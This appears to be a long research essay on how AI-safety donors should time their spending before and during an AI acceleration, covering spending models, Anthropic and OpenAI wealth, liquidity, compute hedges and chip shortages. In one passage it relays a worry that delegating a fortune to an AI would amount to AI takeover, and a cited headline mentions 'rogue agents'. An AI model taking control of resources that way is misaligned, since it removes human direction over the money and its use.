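The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rejects waiting more firmly than Manifund does. He thinks that anyone who expects an intelligence explosion soon should spend their philanthropic money as quickly as possible. A commenter quoted him at length in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion that also included Carol N (2026), who posted Manifund's reply on the forum. Mowshowitz accepts that a donor could make a lot of money by waiting, but says the money "will be vastly less impactful". He argues that by then people will either be dead or have already lost, with no chance that the money is usable, or be winning with plenty of funding, so that each extra dollar achieves little.

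Mowshowitz leaves out crunch time, the period in between, when the outcome is not yet settled. So his argument is strong against saving money until superintelligence exists, but weaker against saving it for the first months of the acceleration. He could reply that the most influential moments come even earlier, for example when governments write laws or companies choose their safety procedures. This is probably true of some decisions, but safety research to be done by AI systems still has to wait until they can do it. Mowshowitz also accepts that donors may hedge across possible futures.

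MacAskill suggests that a donor might eventually "offload" the running of a foundation to an aligned AI system. Manifund replies that waiting for better AI and then handing it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment looks like letting AI take over. It would rather spend while people still have power, and expand the use of AI for good causes during that time. If Manifund is right, a foundation that waits could still own billions of dollars but be unable to judge or direct what its AI systems do with them. During a long wait, the donor's values may also drift, and investing in AI may speed up the race.

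Part of the disagreement is about goals. In the same discussion, Carol N explained that MacAskill thinks futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in how good they are. He therefore cares more about reaching one of the best futures than about preventing extinction, and how to reach one may be clearer during the acceleration. Saved money is much less useful to someone who mainly wants to prevent a catastrophe, because it helps only if the catastrophe hasn't already happened. A reserve for safety work is mostly meant to prevent catastrophe, so MacAskill's argument supports it less strongly than it supports saving for philanthropy in general.

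How much to save also depends on when the acceleration is likely to happen. Forecasts moved earlier in November 2026, after METR, which measures what AI systems can do, published a report on how fast AI research was speeding up. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #194*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's baseline scenario now puts the intelligence explosion in 2027. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance that AI able to fully automate AI research arrives in 2027 below 50%, though not far below.

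If they are right about 2027, the two percentages no longer really conflict. A donor who saves everything for an intelligence explosion in 2027 will have spent most of it before the end of 2029, which is more than even Manifund recommends. The investments would also have less time to grow. If the investments only double, the money's effectiveness or the chance of being able to use it must be much higher for waiting to be worthwhile, as the third row of the table shows. But share prices could rise sharply once the acceleration is visible, and a donor who had already spent everything would miss those gains.

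### What a later dollar would achieve

Manifund's main argument against waiting is that other donors will become rich at the same time. Manifund assumes that impact is proportional to a donor's share of all philanthropic funding. Someone who gives $1 billion this year might provide half of the total. If the donor waits and the money grows tenfold, the $100 billion a year that Manifund expects from new AI fortunes will have grown tenfold too. The donor then has $10 billion in a pool of $1 trillion a year, or 1%, so waiting has cut the donor's impact to a fiftieth.

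The arithmetic is correct, but investment growth doesn't affect the result, because it multiplies the donor's money and everyone else's by the same factor. The donor's share would fall to about 1% even if nobody's investments grew, because $100 billion a year would have joined a field that now receives $2 billion. The argument therefore depends on assuming that this much money will arrive and that impact is proportional to a donor's share.

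A lot of new money will probably become available. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a contributor predicts historically large increases in giving for AI safety. But the sum may be well below $100 billion a year. Forbes Croatia's *AI boom je stvorio novu generaciju mladih filantropa* ("The AI boom has created a new generation of young philanthropists") reports that Jamie Hackleman, who leads a philanthropy centre at JPMorgan's private bank, thinks up to $300 billion could go to philanthropy over the next few years, or about $30 billion a year.

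Only some of this would go to AI safety. The same article describes a podcast appeal against factory farming that raised nearly $2.5 million, and most of the donors worked for AI companies. Lewis Bollard, who runs grantmaking against factory farming at Coefficient Giving, has raised another $40 million for that cause this year. The next table repeats Manifund's calculation with smaller sums, still assuming that everyone's money grows tenfold. The one-tenth share for AI safety is an invented figure.

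| Giving per year, before growth | Giving per year, after growth | Share of a donor with $10 billion | Impact of waiting, relative to giving now |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion (Manifund's figure) | $1 trillion | 1% | 0.02 |
| $30 billion (JPMorgan estimate, all causes) | $300 billion | 3.3% | 0.07 |
| $3 billion (a tenth of that) | $30 billion | 33% | 0.67 |
| $2 billion (no new donors) | $20 billion | 50% | 1 |

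Under Manifund's assumption, waiting can beat giving now only if the donor's investments grow faster than total giving. Waiting does worse in each of the first three rows, but with $3 billion a year the loss is a third instead of 98%. The result therefore depends heavily on how much money flows into AI safety, which nobody knows yet.

The assumption about shares is more doubtful. It implies that the whole field achieves the same amount with $1 trillion as with $2 billion, and that donors merely divide the credit. A better defense is that each doubling of total spending brings the same extra benefit. The value of an extra dollar is then inversely proportional to total spending, so a 500-fold increase in giving would make an extra dollar worth a five-hundredth as much.

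MacAskill and Davidson could accept all this for today's field but deny that it will hold later, because they expect AI labour to raise the field's absorptive capacity. If the field could use 500 times as much money before returns fell to their present level, a dollar in the $1 trillion pool would be as effective as one today, and waiting would be ten times as effective as spending now. Waiting would break even if capacity grew 50-fold and the money was certain to be usable, or 100-fold if there was only an even chance of using it.

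A 50-fold increase is large but conceivable. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the number of AI workers could multiply by about 25 each year, which would produce a 50-fold increase in roughly 15 months. But in the studies by Chen and colleagues and by Kirgis and colleagues, people still had to choose good problems and judge the answers, even though agents worked cheaply and fast. If those tasks stay with people, the field's absorptive capacity will grow much more slowly than the number of agents, and Manifund's conclusion will be close to right.

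### An earlier model of the best schedule

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) addressed the same question four years earlier. The paper, from the research organisation Center on Long-Term Risk, models a single funder who controls all the money for reducing AI risk. Each year, the funder divides it between research, influence over AI developers, and savings. Research covers technical knowledge, skilled people and safe models. Influence includes personal connections as well as laws.

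Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is when AGI arrives. The chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve: slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. The model looks for the spending schedule with the highest overall chance of success:

overall chance = the sum, over all years, of (chance that AGI arrives that year) × (chance of success with the preparation made by then)

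A discount, normally 2% a year, allows for other catastrophes that could make the work useless. The user also chooses how fast money grows, how quickly the returns to spending diminish and how much competition raises the price of influence. Cook and Corlouer started with $4 billion and assumed it would grow by 20% a year at first, slowing to 8.5% over ten years.

They calculated the best share of the funder's capital to spend each year until 2030, for different difficulties of making AI safe and different median dates for AGI:

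| Difficulty of success | AGI around 2030 | AGI around 2040 | AGI around 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

The figures are approximate, and Cook and Corlouer give slightly different ones for the hard cases elsewhere. They estimated that the field was spending at most 3% a year at the time. A funder who had been spending only investment growth would typically do 5–15% better by switching to the best schedule.

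In the model, funders do better to spend a larger share each year when the field's capital grows faster. A funder who expects to be much richer later has less reason to save, because the later work will have enough money anyway. This supports Manifund's position in the 2026 dispute, which is that a large influx of new money is a reason to give sooner.

The model can also include a "fire alarm", when the funder learns that AGI is close and starts spending on last-minute work. This is very similar to drawing down a reserve at the start of crunch time. The model's measure of success rose by 36% with an alarm that let the funder spend 10% of its money over six months, and by 56% with one that allowed 20% over a year. Surprisingly, an alarm also increased how much the funder should spend beforehand.

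The fire-alarm figures are unreliable because the value of late spending in the model depends on the units the user chooses for money. For example, suppose research grows with the square root of money before the alarm and with money to the power 0.3 afterwards. If the user counts in millions of dollars, $1 billion is 1,000, and spending it late produces about a quarter as much research as spending it early. If the user counts in single dollars, spending the same sum late produces only about a sixtieth as much.

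A reviewer found this mistake and others, and judged them large enough to make the model's numbers unreliable, though the general approach seemed sound for a funder who controls the whole budget. The reviewer was criticizing a parallel version of the text, in which the gain over the field's likely spending is 5–35%, compared with 15–50% in the Center's own version. The mistake about units does not affect the main schedules, because they assume no spending after the alarm.

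Two other features limit the model's usefulness to a donor in 2026. First, it has only one funder, while a real donor has to guess what others will do. If every donor waits, good projects go unfunded now and the acceleration begins with far more money than anyone can use, so a donor who expects others to wait should give sooner. Second, Cook and Corlouer assume that the rate at which returns diminish stays constant over time, which they call a serious limitation. This assumption excludes MacAskill and Davidson's prediction that AI labour will let funders spend much more before returns fall.

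A much simpler calculation shows what is at stake in the choice between 5% and 50%. Suppose again that one funder provides all the money, and that each doubling of spending within a period brings the same benefit. The best share to spend before the acceleration is then

1 ÷ (1 + w)

where w is the benefit of doubling spending during the acceleration, divided by the benefit of doubling it beforehand, after allowing for the chance that the money is no longer usable. Spending 5% is right if w is 19. Spending 30% is right if w is about 2.3, and spending 50% if w is 1. Investment growth disappears from the answer, because a tenfold larger sum also makes each later dollar worth a tenth as much. On these assumptions, a donor who wants to spend only 5% beforehand needs to believe that the acceleration offers 19 times the opportunity, and high expected returns do not help to justify it.

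### Spending now to make later spending possible

MacAskill divides philanthropy into three categories: ordinary donations, investments for later giving, and spending now that lets the donor give more effectively at the crucial time. He thinks the third will often look best. Manifund agrees but argues that ordinary donations already serve much of that purpose. A grant made today can start an organisation, which needs years to learn what it does well and to earn trust among its own people and with outsiders. The grant also gives the funder practice and a record of what worked. Manifund doubts that donors can jump from small grants to enormous ones, and names MacKenzie Scott as the classic example of someone who did.

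The rule for comparing spending now with spending later also applies to preparation. If a donor with a $1 billion reserve spends $50 million of it on preparation, this is worthwhile if it makes the remaining $950 million at least 5.3% more effective. Investment growth and the chance of using the money don't change this threshold, because they scale the reserve by the same factor with or without the preparation. The $50 million would pay for ten of Hobbhahn's $5 million pilot projects, and a funder who learned from them which projects deserve $100 million could easily gain more than 5.3%.

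The large amount of new money that Manifund expects makes preparation more attractive. A donor who waits will be one of many during the acceleration, while one who has already tested a method or built a capable organisation makes everyone's later grants more effective. If the preparation improved $30 billion of other donors' spending by just 1%, it would add as much value as another $300 million. Funders should publish their results so that other donors can use them.

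Some spending has to happen early because the work is slow. Denkenberger, commenting on Carol N's post, gave the examples of growing plants in simulated nuclear-winter conditions and building pilot factories, and wanted this done well before AGI because the risks of nuclear war and pandemics may rise as AGI approaches. A dollar spent later on projects like these would achieve almost nothing, and no plausible investment return makes up for that.

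Manifund gives the example of elections. It expects campaigns and their supporters to spend $20 billion on the American elections of 2026 and probably much more in 2028, and it considers wise leadership during an intelligence explosion extremely valuable. Elections have deadlines and can absorb far more money than safety research can. But American law bars charitable foundations from supporting candidates, so donors would have to use money held outside a foundation. It is also hard to predict who would lead wisely, and extra money may change little when others already spend billions.

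### Why small donors should usually give now

MacAskill and Davidson think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. The most obvious reason is that small donors do not run out of good opportunities. Someone with $10,000 can give all of it to the best project that still needs money, but someone with $10 billion can fully fund that project with a small part of the money and then has to fund worse ones or push organisations to grow faster than they can manage.

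The first two rows of the table of invented cases could therefore describe two donors in the same world. Suppose both expect their money to grow tenfold and think they have an even chance of being able to use it. The large donor's last dollar today goes to a mediocre project, and a dollar spent during the acceleration does half as much good as that. The product is 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5, so waiting is better. The small donor's dollar today does five times as much good as the large donor's last one, so the same later dollar does only a tenth as much good as spending now. The product is then 10 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and the small donor should spend now.

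Small donors would also find it harder to use the money later. A large funder can negotiate with an AI company for model access or build a team that directs thousands of agents, but a donor with $10,000 can't do either, even if the money grows to $100,000. Small donors could pool their money, though they would then depend on whoever ran the pool to act quickly and well.

In Cook and Corlouer's model, a funder with a tenth of the money should save a larger share of it, but this result may not apply to small donors. The model's funder controls the entire field's budget and saves to reach the steep part of the success curve. A small donor in a field that already has billions does not have to reach it alone.

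## Holding the money: size, liquidity and hedges against dearer compute

Large donors saving for the acceleration have to decide what to hold until then. Most of the new money that might pay for safety work is in shares of Anthropic and OpenAI. The value of these shares can change by billions of dollars in a week, and Anthropic's founders and staff cannot yet sell most of theirs.

### How much money there is

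Before Anthropic's stock-market listing, the AI safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman estimated that almost $100 billion was available for AI safety philanthropy, mostly from Anthropic. He said another reasonable person put the figure at about $40 billion. Safety non-profits were spending about $1 billion a year, so even the lower sum would last them 40 years without any investment growth. Stein-Perlman reckons that about $2 billion invested today would cover eight years of spending at this rate, which implies returns of roughly 50% a year.

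He concludes that there is around 30 times as much money as safety organisations can use. He thinks AI labour bought during an intelligence explosion is one of the few things that could absorb almost any amount. But he is very uncertain about this, and doubts that the importance of such labour is enough to show that donors could spend $10 billion or more on it effectively. He advises spending faster now.

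Press reports often give much larger figures, but these cover giving to every cause. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. His figure is close to one based on an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. She put the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion, and giving away a tenth of that each year would come to $37 billion. If valuations doubled and donors paid out a larger share, the annual figure could approach $100 billion, which Manifund assumed when it argued against waiting.

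Actual giving is still far below this. Coefficient Giving expects to give $2 billion in 2026, about half of it to global health charities. The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion, or roughly 0.5% of its stake in OpenAI. The next table lists the main sources of new money. Most of its Anthropic figures come from Canelakes's *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026), and the employees' row uses her numbers scaled to the share price on 23 November.

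| Source | Approximate value | When donors could spend it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's shares in OpenAI | $180–220 billion | After OpenAI lists, or through private sales |
| Anthropic founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112 billion at $83 a share | After a lock-up of up to a year, if they keep the pledge |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | Anthropic has given no timetable |
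| Anthropic employees' pledges and the company's matching gifts | $70 billion at $87.64 a share | Mostly from spring 2027 |

Only part of this will go to AI safety. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) models how much might remain after allowing for shares that donors can't sell, money they don't pay out and grants to other causes. In the main scenario, annual funding for AI safety jumps from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, then stays almost flat until 2035. The field could responsibly use only $0.92 billion in 2028. About $20 billion would build up by 2032 as an unplanned reserve.

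The model counts only two sources of money, the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders, so its results are very sensitive to both. A change of one percentage point in the founders' combined stake in Anthropic changes the model's estimate of annual safety funding by about $326 million. That is more than the $220 million Chuzeville counts for the whole field in 2025. Chuzeville's count uses a stricter definition of safety work than Stein-Perlman's $1 billion figure does. Chuzeville presents the model as a scenario, not a forecast.

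Even the largest of these sums is small compared with what AI companies spend on compute. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, and has to pay $70 billion of this within 12 months. A reserve of $1 billion would cover about five days of those payments, so its holder would have to accept whatever price the large buyers had set.

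### Why shares and pledges are not cash

Berger's projection assumes that both companies list their shares, but OpenAI's listing was only planned when he made the projection. Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each on 18 November 2026, and they opened at $111.50 when trading began the next day. By the close on 23 November, after three sessions, they had fallen 21% to $87.64.

Shares in a private company are hard to sell because they have no public market and the company often restricts who may buy them. A listing removes these obstacles, but existing owners have usually agreed not to sell for a set period, called a lock-up. Most holders of Anthropic shares face a lock-up of up to 180 days, which ends by mid-May 2027. For the founders and other large holders, it can last up to 365 days. The Tech Portal reports some exceptions, including one that lets employees sell up to 10% of their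 holdings from the first day.

If the intelligence explosion comes in 2027, as in Kokotajlo's baseline scenario, crunch time could begin while the founders still can't sell most of their shares. They could get cash sooner by borrowing against the shares, if the lock-up allowed it, but a lender would demand repayment or more collateral if the share price fell.

Large sales also push the price down. The Public Benefit Fund holds 847 million shares, almost as many as the 980 million Anthropic sold in its record-breaking offering. Selling them all quickly would be like repeating that offering, possibly in the same months as thousands of employees were selling their shares. The $74 billion in the table is the number of shares multiplied by the latest price, and a quick sale would raise less.

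A pledge is even less certain. Anthropic's filing describes the founders' pledges as voluntary and revocable, and the founders have not decided when they will give or to whom. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the pledges at about $80 billion in October, less than a month before the offering price raised their value to $112 billion. The historian Benjamin Soskis says in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

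Many employees give through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity that a donor pays into now, for tax reasons, and recommends grants from later. The gift is final, which makes it a firmer commitment than a pledge, but the law sets no deadline for paying the money out. A donor-advised fund can therefore hold a reserve for years, though some of the money may never reach a recipient.

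A funder may therefore own billions and still be unable to spend $100 million next week. Suppose it wants to spend $1 billion over six months of crunch time, or about $167 million a month. If selling shares in an orderly way takes three months, it needs about $500 million in cash or short-term government bonds at the start.

### Mission hedging

Cash is safe for paying next year's salaries, but it offers no protection if compute becomes much more expensive. A compute hedge is an investment that gains value when compute prices rise sharply. It is one form of mission hedging, a strategy that the economist Brigitte Roth Tran developed for charitable endowments. For example, a charity that fights climate change might buy oil shares. If the oil industry does well, emissions rise and the charity's work becomes more urgent, but the charity also has more money to spend on it.

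The strategy can work even if the investment doesn't have a higher average return than others. What the charity wants to maximise is

expected good = average growth × average good per dollar + covariance of growth and good per dollar

The covariance is positive if the investment tends to grow most in the futures where each dollar does the most good. Suppose, with invented figures, that a calm future and an urgent one are equally likely, and that a dollar does one unit of good in the calm future and three in the urgent one. An investment that doubles in both futures yields an average of 4 units of good per dollar invested. Another investment triples in the urgent future and stays flat in the calm one. It also doubles on average, but it yields 9 units in the urgent future and 1 in the calm one, for an average of 5, and the covariance is the 1-unit difference between the two averages.

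It is less obvious whether this applies to compute. During crunch time, AI labour can do research that it could not do before, so each hour of chip time may be worth much more. But if the price of that hour also rises, a dollar buys fewer hours. Expensive compute is a reason to hold more money for that future only if the value of an hour rises proportionally more than its price, or if having very little compute would be disastrous.

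### A compute hedge in numbers

At $2 per chip-hour, a $1 billion reserve would buy 500 million hours today, enough to run about 114,000 chips for six months. The holder can keep it all in cash, or put some or all of it into an asset whose value moves exactly in proportion to the price of compute. That asset would be worth five times as much if the price rose to $10 per chip-hour, and half as much if it fell to $1.

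| Price per chip-hour | All in cash | Half in the hedge | All in the hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1,000 million hours | 750 million | 500 million |
| $2 | 500 million hours | 500 million | 500 million |
| $10 | 100 million hours | 300 million | 500 million |

If half the reserve is in the hedge and the price rises to $10 an hour, the $500 million in cash is unchanged and the hedged half grows to $2.5 billion. Together they buy 300 million hours, three times as many as an all-cash reserve would. If the price falls to $1, the hedged half shrinks to $250 million and the reserve buys 750 million hours, a quarter fewer than if it were all cash. The holder gives up some compute if prices fall in order to have more if they rise. Hedging the whole reserve has the same effect as buying 500 million hours today for later use.

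These figures assume a perfect hedge. A real asset could fall just when compute becomes scarce, for example if a war or an export ban stops a chipmaker from delivering. If the price rises to $10 but the asset drops to a fifth of its value, a half-hedged reserve is worth $600 million and buys 60 million hours, fewer than an unhedged reserve would buy.

### How much of the reserve to hedge

The table may make hedging look more attractive than it is. Suppose a chip-hour will cost $10 with probability 1/9 and $1 otherwise. The average price is then $2, so the hedge neither gains nor loses money on average. A reserve in cash buys 900 million chip-hours on average, a half-hedged one 700 million and a fully hedged one 500 million. Someone who only wanted the most chip-hours on average would not hedge, because hedging leaves less money to spend when compute is cheap and each dollar buys the most.

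The previous section assumed that each doubling of spending brings the same benefit. If this is also true of compute, and a doubling is worth as much when compute is expensive as when it is cheap, the price of compute should not affect how the funder invests. A tenfold higher price takes away the same number of doublings from a rich funder as from a poor one, so extra money does no more good in the expensive future than in the cheap one. On these assumptions, too, the funder should stay in cash.

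A hedge becomes worthwhile if a doubling of compute does more for safety in the expensive future than in the cheap one. This is plausible, because compute may be expensive precisely when AI has become good at research and the outcome is still open. In the example, the best ratio of money in the expensive future to money in the cheap one equals the ratio of what a doubling is worth in each. A half-hedged reserve has $3 billion in the expensive future and $750 million in the cheap one, so it is the right choice if a doubling is worth four times as much in the expensive future. A full hedge is right if a doubling is worth ten times as much there.

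Some projects also need a minimum amount of compute. If an experiment is useless with fewer than 250 million chip-hours, an unhedged reserve cannot pay for it at $10 an hour, but a half-hedged one can. A funder may reasonably accept less compute on average to avoid failing completely on such a project, but has less reason to if its projects can be scaled down gradually.

Low compute prices also don't guarantee safety, because AI research could accelerate while chip time stays cheap if rapid progress in algorithms lets developers do more with each chip. A compute hedge would then pay nothing, even though the funder might need every dollar. The price of compute is only one sign of an acceleration, so the funder should ask which signs a particular asset tracks.

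### AI shares

Funders can buy AI shares today. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, should profit from a shortage as long as it can still deliver chips. Companies that rent out chips should profit from higher rents. The effect on a company like Anthropic is unclear, because it sells AI labour but also needs a lot of compute.

Share prices depend on expected profits over many years, so they can move long before the price of compute does, or in the opposite direction. On 23 November 2026, the Nasdaq index jumped about 6% after Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, while Anthropic's shares fell 1.4%. Four days earlier, Anthropic had ended its first day of trading 17% above its offering price, even as American indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). A few days of trading can't establish a pattern, but they illustrate how much news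 about one company can affect share prices.

Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, quotes an investor who sees the recent weakness of chip and infrastructure shares as a sign that the market is moving on from "investment in compute at any cost". If he is right, AI labour could become more valuable while chipmakers' shares fall. Holding shares in a mix of chipmakers, AI developers, data-centre owners and power companies would protect a reserve from such shifts better than holding any single company, though not from a fall in the whole sector.

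The funders with the most money mostly face the opposite choice. Someone whose wealth consists of Anthropic shares already has a large bet on AI and needs to decide how much of it to sell. Keeping all the shares corresponds to the last column of the table, which was right only if a doubling of compute was worth ten times as much in the expensive future. Anthropic shares are also a much less reliable hedge than the perfect one in the table, so even a funder who believes strongly in mission hedging would probably want to sell a good part of them once the lock-up ends. Holding the shares also gives a funder a financial interest in the company's success, which can conflict with safety work.

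Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company to the Public Benefit Fund for every 50% increase in the company's value above a baseline, reportedly the $83 offering price. The first addition could come at about $124.50 a share. If the board made it in full, the fund would be worth about $148 billion, twice its value at $87.64 a share, after a rise of only 42% in the share price. A reserve with this design would grow especially fast in a boom. However, Anthropic has not set the fund aside for safety work, and the board doesn't have to make the additions.

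If AI shares crash, on the other hand, many safety funders will lose money at the same time. The Next Web points out that the budget for independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations. Safety money could still be urgently needed after a crash, because investors might be selling in response to a serious AI accident, which would also put outside researchers in great demand. Funders therefore have good reason to keep the money for the next few years' normal grants out of AI shares.

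### Futures on the rental price of chips

A more direct hedge would be a contract on the price of compute. CME Group (2026), which runs several large American exchanges, announced in August that it would launch two such futures contracts on 5 October, subject to regulatory review. One tracks the rental price of Nvidia's H100 chip, and the other tracks the rental price of the newer B200. Both use price indexes from the data company Silicon Data.

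A futures contract fixes a price now for a later date. finanzen.at's *CME startet Compute-Futures* (2026) ("CME launches compute futures") reports that both contracts would settle in cash, so nobody delivers any chips. If a funder agrees on $2 an hour and the index ends at $10, the seller pays the funder the $8 difference for every hour in the contract. If the index ends at $1, the funder pays the seller $1 for every hour.

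Each contract represents a month's rent of one chip. At $2 an hour and about 730 hours a month, a contract is worth $1,460, so even a small organisation could use one. A funder would need about 342,000 contracts to cover 250 million hours. Together with $1 billion in cash, they would produce the middle column of the table, with a gain of $2 billion at $10 an hour and a loss of $250 million at $1.

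Neither contract had begun trading by late November 2026. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, first extended its review by 45 days. 聯合新聞網's *美期貨交易委員會延後核准算力期貨 交易所受挫* ("US futures regulator delays approval of compute futures, a setback for exchanges"), relaying the Financial Times, reports a second extension of at least 60 days, so trading can't start before early 2027. The CFTC worries that rental prices are opaque, that a few suppliers control the market and that someone could manipulate the index. Srinivasan (2026) reports in *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* that the agency has received more than 100 responses to its request for advice.

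Intercontinental Exchange is preparing similar contracts, and so is Kalshi, which runs a market for bets on future events. *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, complained in August that Kalshi already offered a similar product. The Financial Times report, however, describes that product as only announced.

No one yet knows how large an order this market could fill. If few people trade in it, a funder might find no seller for 342,000 contracts, or find one only at a price well above $2. A funder that bought so many would also be the kind of dominant participant that worries the CFTC.

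### How a futures hedge could fail

The buyer of a contract first deposits a fraction of its value, called margin. Each day until the contract ends, the exchange adds gains to the buyer's account and deducts losses. If the balance falls too low, the exchange demands more cash, which is known as a margin call.

A funder that hedges with futures needs plenty of cash to cover temporary losses. Suppose it holds contracts for 250 million hours of compute at $2 an hour, and the price dips to $1.50, then climbs to $10. The dip costs the funder $125 million, which it must pay within about a day. If its wealth consists of shares it can't sell, it may fail to pay, and its broker will then close the contracts. The funder loses the $125 million and gains nothing when the price rises to $10.

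Futures also expire, and nobody knows when an acceleration will come. The funder would have to keep replacing contracts, possibly for years, and pay more each time if later months cost more than the current price. With oil or gold, storage limits the size of this gap, because traders can buy the commodity now, store it and deliver it later. 杨, in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本* ("CME to launch compute futures on 5 October, tracking H100 and B200 rental costs"), notes that this does not work for compute, because an unused chip-hour is lost. If many buyers want protection against the same surge in demand for chips, little prevents sellers from charging heavily for it.

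The most serious problem is basis risk, the risk that the hedge does not move with the price the holder will pay. Rental contracts differ in length, location and equipment, and Sachwert Magazin's *Die Milliardenfrage hinter dem KI-Rohstoff Rechenleistung* ("The billion-dollar question behind computing power, AI's raw material") warns that an index may therefore miss a company's real costs. CME Group explained in May that Silicon Data's indexes measure on-demand rents. But a safety funder mainly wants AI labour from the best available model, and the price of that labour depends on the newest chips and on what the model's owner decides to charge.

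A hedge tied to H100 rents can help a funder but protect it much less than expected. For example, a funder might hold $1 billion and contracts for 500 million H100-hours at $2 an hour. During the acceleration, frontier AI labour becomes ten times as expensive, but H100 rent only doubles to $4 an hour because the best models run on newer chips. The contracts gain $1 billion, so the funder has $2 billion and can buy a fifth of the AI labour it had planned to buy, compared with a tenth without the hedge.

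The hedge could also do harm. If many new chips arrive and the rent of an H100 falls to $1, the funder loses $500 million on its contracts. If frontier AI labour has meanwhile become five times as expensive, the remaining $500 million buys a tenth of the planned work instead of a fifth. B200 contracts would reduce this risk for a while, but Nvidia will keep releasing newer chips, so a funder that might hold the reserve for five years would have to keep switching to contracts for newer chips.

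Finally, a contract that settles in cash protects a funder against higher prices, but only while compute and model access are still for sale. The funder could make $4 billion on its contracts and find that AI companies had already reserved all the chips, or that the owner of the best model had stopped selling access.

### What a funder could hold in 2026

A funder couldn't use compute futures in 2026, so it could choose only among cash, bonds, shares, and options on shares. A call option gives the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a certain date. It can gain many times its cost in a boom, and the buyer can't lose more than what it paid for the option, so there are no margin calls. But a funder that replaced its expired options every year while waiting for the acceleration would slowly use up its reserve.

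A simple plan for a $1 billion reserve would be to hold half in cash and short-term government bonds and half in a broad selection of AI shares. The first half would cover about three months of spending at $167 million a month, which would give the funder time to sell the shares gradually, at prices that might by then be much higher. If AI shares fell by 80%, the reserve would still be worth $600 million. The right split could be very different, because it depends on how much more valuable the funder expects compute to be during an acceleration, which can't be read from market prices.

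A funder that fears a chip shortage more than a high price needs to own chips or have a contract that obliges a supplier to provide them.

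## Holding compute: owned chips, recall contracts and public machines

In early 2026, a buyer with plenty of money could still fail to rent AI chips. *The Great GPU Shortage* (SemiAnalysis, 2026) reports that every type had sold out for on-demand rental, which is by the hour and without a long contract. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps AI companies find chips, looked for just 64 of Nvidia's H100s or H200s, and half of the suppliers it asked had none left. Customers had already booked all the new capacity that suppliers expected before August or September. A funder that entered crunch time in March with $1 billion in cash might have waited five months for a large cluster.

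### Why money may not buy chips

Higher prices do not clear this market quickly. Suppliers rarely change their on-demand prices, so in a shortage the chips run out before prices rise. Tenants who already have chips keep them. AI companies renewed the contracts on their old clusters, so those chips never came back onto the market. Suppliers could pick their customers, and they asked for longer contracts and larger upfront payments.

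Long contracts are a particular problem for a reserve. At $2 an hour per chip, $1 billion would rent about 114,000 chips for six months. These would draw about 240 megawatts, by SemiAnalysis' conversion for Nvidia's GB300 chips. AI companies usually rent clusters that large for four or five years. If suppliers insisted on five years, the same chips would cost about $10 billion. The funder could sublet them for the other four and a half years, but it would lose money if rents fell.

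GPU rents rose for most of 2026. SemiAnalysis puts the price of an H100 on a one-year contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a median advertised price of $3.53 by mid-October, well above what tenants were paying. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that rents had risen since January by 160% for the H200 and 120% for the B200.

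Buying chips also became more expensive. *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*, in The New Indian Express, reports that the price of one Nvidia workstation chip has risen from $8,565 at its launch in March 2025 to $16,000, and that analysts expect memory chips to stay scarce through 2027. Large companies protect themselves with long-term supply agreements. *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* describes Anthropic's agreement to buy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's chips, and quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, doubting that the shortage would ease soon.

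The chip shortage may have eased. In late 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a surplus that had built up within weeks. Other figures from the same period are mixed. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (28 November 2026) reported that prices rose over the week for the B200, H100 and H200 but fell for the B300. If chips can go from sold out to unsold within a year, a funder should sign its contracts during a surplus, when suppliers will accept terms they would refuse in a shortage.

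### Five ways to secure capacity

In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra suggested that a funder could own chips, rent them to businesses in "peacetime" and switch them to AI labour in crunch time. She presented this as the extreme form of a compute hedge. The table compares it with four alternatives.

| Arrangement | What the holder pays now | What it can call on | How fast | What could block it |
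|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owned chips, rented out | The full purchase price and running costs | Every chip whose tenant has left | Hours to a year, depending on the tenants' contracts | Tenants who stay, or a loss of power or hosting |
| Reserved cloud capacity | Rent for the whole period, often in advance | Every reserved chip | At once | The reservation may end before crunch time starts |
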